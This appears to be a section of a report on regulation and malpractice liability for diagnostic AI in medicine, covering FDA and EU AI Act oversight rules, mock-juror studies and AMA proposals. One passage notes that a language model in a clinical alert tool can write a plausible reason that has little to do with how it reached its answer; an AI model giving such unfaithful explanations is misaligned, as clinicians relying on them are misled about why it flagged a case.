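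Published savings usually cover only reading and leave out the silent trial, the logs and the meetings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites one such figure, a 33.5% reduction in workload in a Danish region. Disagreement flags save no reading time, so a hospital has to justify monitoring them by the missed cases they find.

Small hospitals could share the work. Ten with the same software could each review 300 agreed normals and combine the results. The combined rate could look good even if one hospital's rate was several times higher, so each would still need to watch its own flag rates by machine and patient group, though software can do most of that counting.

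## What does the law require, and who is liable when the AI and the clinician disagree?

US and EU device rules control what diagnostic software may do, but they generally leave the decision to the clinician when the clinician and the software disagree. A patient harmed by that decision can sue, though courts have decided few such cases. In experiments, mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding than for missing an abnormality that the AI also missed. A disagreement flag can therefore increase the clinician's legal risk even when it protects the patient.

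### How the FDA classifies diagnostic software

The FDA classifies software by its intended use, so the same image model can fall into different categories if its maker markets it for different uses.

| What the software does | FDA category | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a clinician that an urgent scan is waiting | Triage and notification | It may not mark a spot on the original image or remove a scan from the queue |
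| Marks areas that may be abnormal | Computer-aided detection | It may not replace the radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis |
| Assesses a suspicious area, for example how likely it is to be cancer | Computer-aided diagnosis | The clinician makes the diagnosis |
| Gives a result without a clinician, like IDx-DR | Retinal diagnostic software | It may work only on the patients and cameras in its authorisation |

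A product with only triage clearance is not authorised to make the final decision on low-scoring scans that no clinician has read. In practice, though, an alert about a possible brain bleed is hard to distinguish from an opinion that there is one, so triage software can produce the same disagreements as diagnostic software.

Makers of triage software mainly have to show how accurate it is on its own and how quickly it sends an alert. For detection and diagnosis software, the FDA usually expects a study of clinicians reading with and without it. Neither test directly measures how often the AI is right when the clinician disagrees, so a hospital that wants to use disagreement flags has to measure this itself.

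Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software falls outside the device rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently check the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA slightly relaxed its reading of these conditions to tolerate software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

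Any flag based on analysis of a scan fails the first condition, even if the software gives a clear explanation for it. A program that only looks for contradictions in the text of a report might qualify. A US version of AI Consult, the tool that checks clinical officers' notes in Kenya, would be harder to classify. It gives a reason for each alert, but a language model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a clinician with a patient waiting may have no time to check it.

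The exemption can leave important software with little outside scrutiny. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post from the technology consultancy Cognizant, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used as decision support without FDA clearance. In an outside validation study, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

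### Changes and monitoring in the United States

A device change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, makers have been able to get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe each change, how the maker will test it and what risks it brings. A maker could use such a plan to retrain its model for a new scanner, but not to turn a triage product into one that diagnoses.

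Monitoring duties are weaker. Makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, and makers must also report some malfunctions. These reports are a poor way to detect falling sensitivity, because a missed cancer may come to light years later and perhaps nobody will connect it with the software. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance encourages makers to plan how they will monitor performance, but it is not binding.

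Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed score, fits these rules badly. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. On these two scales, a breast screening flag and an AI that leaves mammograms unread by clinicians could do similar harm by missing a cancer, but the second acts far more independently.

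The paper also proposes testing generative AI somewhat the way medical schools test doctors. A maker would first test the AI's knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. For some products, a silent trial could be enough for the second stage. After approval, makers might have to monitor the underlying language model as well as their own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

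None of this is policy yet. *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (Mondaq, 2026), a commentary by lawyers, says it would almost certainly require new legislation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

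States are adding their own rules. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) mentions a new California law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. A hospital that punished radiologists for overriding its software might break such a law.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the EU, most diagnostic AI must satisfy two sets of rules. The Medical Device Regulation already requires an independent body to certify nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. The AI Act treats devices that need this certification as high-risk, which adds further duties, including human oversight under Article 14. The same body can check compliance with both sets of rules in one assessment, so the maker does not need two certificates.

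Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is working abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. The article names automation bias as something they should be aware of. Makers can build these safeguards into the software or specify steps for the hospital to take.

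Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, requires a hospital to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Formally, then, a junior radiologist who isn't allowed to overrule the AI cannot oversee it.

Jabbour and colleagues' experiments with biased AI suggest that making people aware of automation bias may achieve little. A maker could argue more convincingly that its oversight is effective if radiologists recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's result, although Article 14 doesn't require this.

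These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification. Diagnostic devices fall under the later date, but software that ranks people in an emergency department may have to comply by the earlier one, because the list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Devices on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

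In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly. If that became law, any equivalent duty would have to come from medical-device legislation.

### Can an AI clear normal cases unread under Article 14?

A hospital can probably use a diagnostic AI without having a clinician confirm every result, if it has real control over the system as a whole. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, so it allows for systems that act with some independence. It requires two people to verify each match when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The drafters could have required a check on every case for medical devices too, but they did not.

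The main difficulty is the power to disregard or reverse a result in a particular case. A radiologist who never opens a mammogram the software has cleared has no reason to reverse that result. A hospital could partly solve this by holding normal results for a day and letting staff send any scan to a human reader, for instance if the woman mentioned a lump. Blinded re-reading of a random sample would help the hospital notice if the software starts missing more cancers.

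Managers must also be able to stop the system in practice, which is hard if they no longer have enough staff to read the scans.

Vara's certificate for clearing mammograms doesn't settle the question, because the company obtained it before Article 14 applied. The company's daily checks are the kind of control the article seems to require, but a regulator might consider them too weak if they track only how many scans the software clears and not how many cancers it misses.

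### What mock jurors think of a rejected warning

Device approval doesn't determine who is liable when a diagnosis is wrong. A patient suing for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Breach is usually the hardest of these to judge in a missed diagnosis, because competent radiologists also miss abnormalities.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied how AI changes that judgement in a paper published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 participants considered a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In some versions the AI had found the abnormality, in others it had also missed it, and in others there was no AI.

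Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the AI had flagged a finding the radiologist rejected, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. In both cases, the share was lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. This difference matters more than the percentages themselves, which also depend on how badly the hypothetical patients were hurt. One had irreversible brain damage and the other died.

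Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they also learned the AI's error rate. But much depends on which error rate a jury hears. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, a patient's lawyer could truthfully say that the software correctly classifies 95% of healthy people. The radiologist's lawyer could reply, also truthfully, that 480 of its 489 disagreement flags were false alarms. Only the second figure applies to the radiologist's decision, which was whether to act on a disagreement flag.

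Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way the radiologist worked affected people's judgments, in a study of 282 participants published in *Nature Health* (2026). They used the same hypothetical case as before, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. About 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

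This is encouraging for disagreement flags, because a flag after an independent reading naturally leads to a second look. Still, about half of the participants blamed a radiologist who had looked twice. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also missed the abnormality. A second look also takes time, and if the record shows only that it took place, a jury could give a careless one as much credit as a careful one.

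### Does following the AI protect a physician?

Some legal scholars instead expected physicians to face claims for following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in an experiment with 2,000 US adults. A larger team repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts have more influence than the jurors who decide many US cases.

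In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a chemotherapy dose harms a woman with ovarian cancer. In the scenario's four versions, the AI recommends either the standard or a non-standard dose, and the physician either accepts or rejects the advice. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

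| Average rating | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose, physician accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI recommended the standard dose, physician rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| AI recommended a non-standard dose, physician accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI recommended a non-standard dose, physician rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

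(The paper prints 60.07 for the physicians' third rating, an obvious slip for 6.07.)

Comparing patients who got the same dose shows the effect of the AI's opinion most clearly. In the first and last rows, the physician gave the standard dose, and US adults rated the decision 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose. In the two middle rows, the physician gave a non-standard dose, and ratings were again 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Among German physicians, the AI's support raised ratings by 0.76 points when the dose was non-standard, but by only 0.24 points when it was standard, a difference that could be due to chance.

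Following the AI therefore seems to give a physician some protection, including in a system that relies on experts. The results are less alarming than those of the radiology study because participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable, with every average above the midpoint of the scale. Choosing a dose is a matter of judgement, whereas a bleed on a scan looks obvious once someone has pointed it out.

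The sample also has weaknesses. The team excluded over 40% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing. The 248 physicians were volunteers from four academic hospitals, so they may judge colleagues differently from the experts German courts appoint.

### What mock juries leave out

These participants read a short account online and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts for both sides, watch the radiologist give evidence, and deliberate together. A trial could weaken the AI's influence, because a defence expert would explain false alarms at length. It could also strengthen that influence if the patient's lawyer showed jurors the scan with the AI's box around the tumour.

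Most malpractice claims also end without a jury verdict because the parties settle or the patient drops the case. A mock jury can show how lawyers might value a claim but not how many patients will sue. Tacconelli and colleagues note that their study assumes harm has occurred, whereas a physician's actual risk also depends on how likely the harm was. If following the AI prevents more missed bleeds, it reduces lawsuits regardless of what jurors think of it.

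Real cases provide little guidance yet. In the article on doctors' call for a liability shield, Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Other vendors have an obvious reason to include the same clause in their contracts.

### How a stored flag becomes evidence

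When a radiologist misses a tumour without AI, the evidence is an image and a report, and the two sides can argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. A disagreement flag adds a dated record that software found the tumour, outlined it and warned the radiologist. If the system also logs that the radiologist dismissed the flag after four seconds without giving a reason, the patient's lawyer needs little expert help to explain what happened.

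*Radiologist burnout*, a review of stress in the profession, mentions that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. Once the AI Act's duties apply, European hospitals will have to keep logs for at least six months, though a missed cancer may take years to appear. Many US states protect peer review records from use in lawsuits. That protection may cover a later audit but is less likely to cover a warning that appeared while the radiologist was working on the case.

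Hindsight makes such a record look stronger than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. A jury also sees only the flag that turned out to be right, not the flags that radiologists correctly rejected. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. If a few of the women concerned later have cancer in the marked area, each of their alerts could be striking evidence in court.

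The same record can help the defence if it includes a reason for overruling the AI, even if the report itself doesn't give one. A short note in the log, such as "unchanged since 2023", shows that the radiologist looked at the flagged area and compared it with an earlier scan.

Deleting the flags would be a poor solution, because the hospital needs them for monitoring and a court could treat a missing record with suspicion.

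### Pressure to order more tests

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit can order another scan instead of rejecting a flag. Bernstein told Bettelheim that this kind of defensive medicine could raise costs and make patients more anxious. In the GEMINI study, for example, senior readers dismissed 1,290 of 1,345 flags. Had they recalled every flagged woman to be safe, nearly 12% of all the women screened would have had unnecessary or at least unplanned tests.

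*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a separate European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% expected the radiologist and the manufacturer to share that responsibility.

This fear may fade with use, at least in some countries. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes interviews at an NHS service that used AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Before the software was introduced, radiologists named liability as their main ethical and legal concern. Some were wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. However, the NHS usually defends and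 pays negligence claims on its hospital doctors' behalf, so a US radiologist with personal malpractice insurance has more reason to stay cautious.

No study in this group counts the extra tests that fear of liability causes. A hospital could test for this effect by comparing how often radiologists accept flags when the system stores them and when it doesn't, though the need to keep records would make the experiment hard to run.

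### When patients blame the hospital

Patients can also blame the hospital. The Institute of Metabolic Science at the University of Cambridge summarises two 2026 studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues. Participants were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action after an adverse event that involved AI than after one that involved only a human physician. These reactions were weaker when the physician seemed to work actively with the AI rather than just rely on it.

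Johns Hopkins researchers quoted in Bettelheim's article on legal jeopardy found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. The two findings are compatible because AI can increase the blame on a hospital and still leave the physician with the largest share.

The Cambridge result gives hospitals a reason to keep clinicians visibly involved, and it suggests that patients may react badly to a missed cancer on a scan that no clinician read. But the experiments measured how involved the physician appeared to be. A physician who signs whatever the AI produces might calm patients as much as one who checks it, without making the diagnosis safer.

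### Should makers take the blame?

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to shield physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. It wants manufacturers and vendors to be held responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require physicians to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

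The AMA had already proposed a more even division of accountability in October. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) explains that the AMA would assign it according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the group also objects to indemnification clauses, which let a vendor make its customer pay if a patient sues.

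There is a good case for some of this. A physician can't inspect a model's training data, and may not be able to tell that its advice is based on an incomplete laboratory result. If the hospital requires the software, the physician can't avoid the risk by refusing to use it. Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", an easy target for claims about systems they barely control.

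Who is liable depends on who made the mistake. The table shows how ordinary negligence and product liability rules would probably apply to a missed disease.

| What happened | Case against the clinician | Case against the maker or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the disease and the clinician rejected the flag | Stronger, because of the recorded warning | Weak against the maker, because the software worked |
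| The clinician suspected the disease but accepted the AI's negative result | Possible, for abandoning a sound opinion | Possible, if the AI misses more than the maker stated |
| Both missed it | Depends on how visible it was | Weak, if the AI performs as the maker described |
| The AI cleared the scan and nobody read it | Usually none, because no clinician gave an opinion | The main route to compensation |

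The first row shows a problem with the AMA's policy. If the law protected a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag, the patient usually couldn't recover from the vendor either, since its product had found the bleed. Unless the hospital was also at fault, a patient with a strong complaint might get nothing. Courts could avoid this with a narrower rule, under which rejecting the AI's advice wouldn't by itself prove negligence, but the patient could still argue that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed.

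Making manufacturers pay for every error raises other difficulties. The hospital often chooses the threshold, decides whether the AI reads first or second, and buys the scanners, and these choices affect how many cases the AI misses. A manufacturer that had to pay regardless might raise its prices or set the software to flag far more scans, because a false alarm rarely leads to a large claim. Clinicians fully protected from liability would also have less reason to check the AI carefully.

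Phillips (2026) draws on a consultation paper from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce to make the case for ordinary negligence law in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*. Negligence law is flexible because a court can ask in each case who owed the patient a duty, what standard applied and whether a breach caused the harm. But the patient may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a complicated model with several suppliers.

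Product liability avoids part of that problem, because a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. But courts in England and Wales have held that software alone is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so the Act probably doesn't cover most diagnostic AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A patient would still have to argue that a missed cancer amounts to a defect, which is hard if the maker disclosed that its software misses one cancer in ten.

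A more radical proposal would have states license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, in some cases without human supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill to do this from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group. A patient's reliance on such a service would create a provider–patient relationship, the usual basis for a malpractice claim, which would give patients a clear defendant in cases that no clinician sees. But if a state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.
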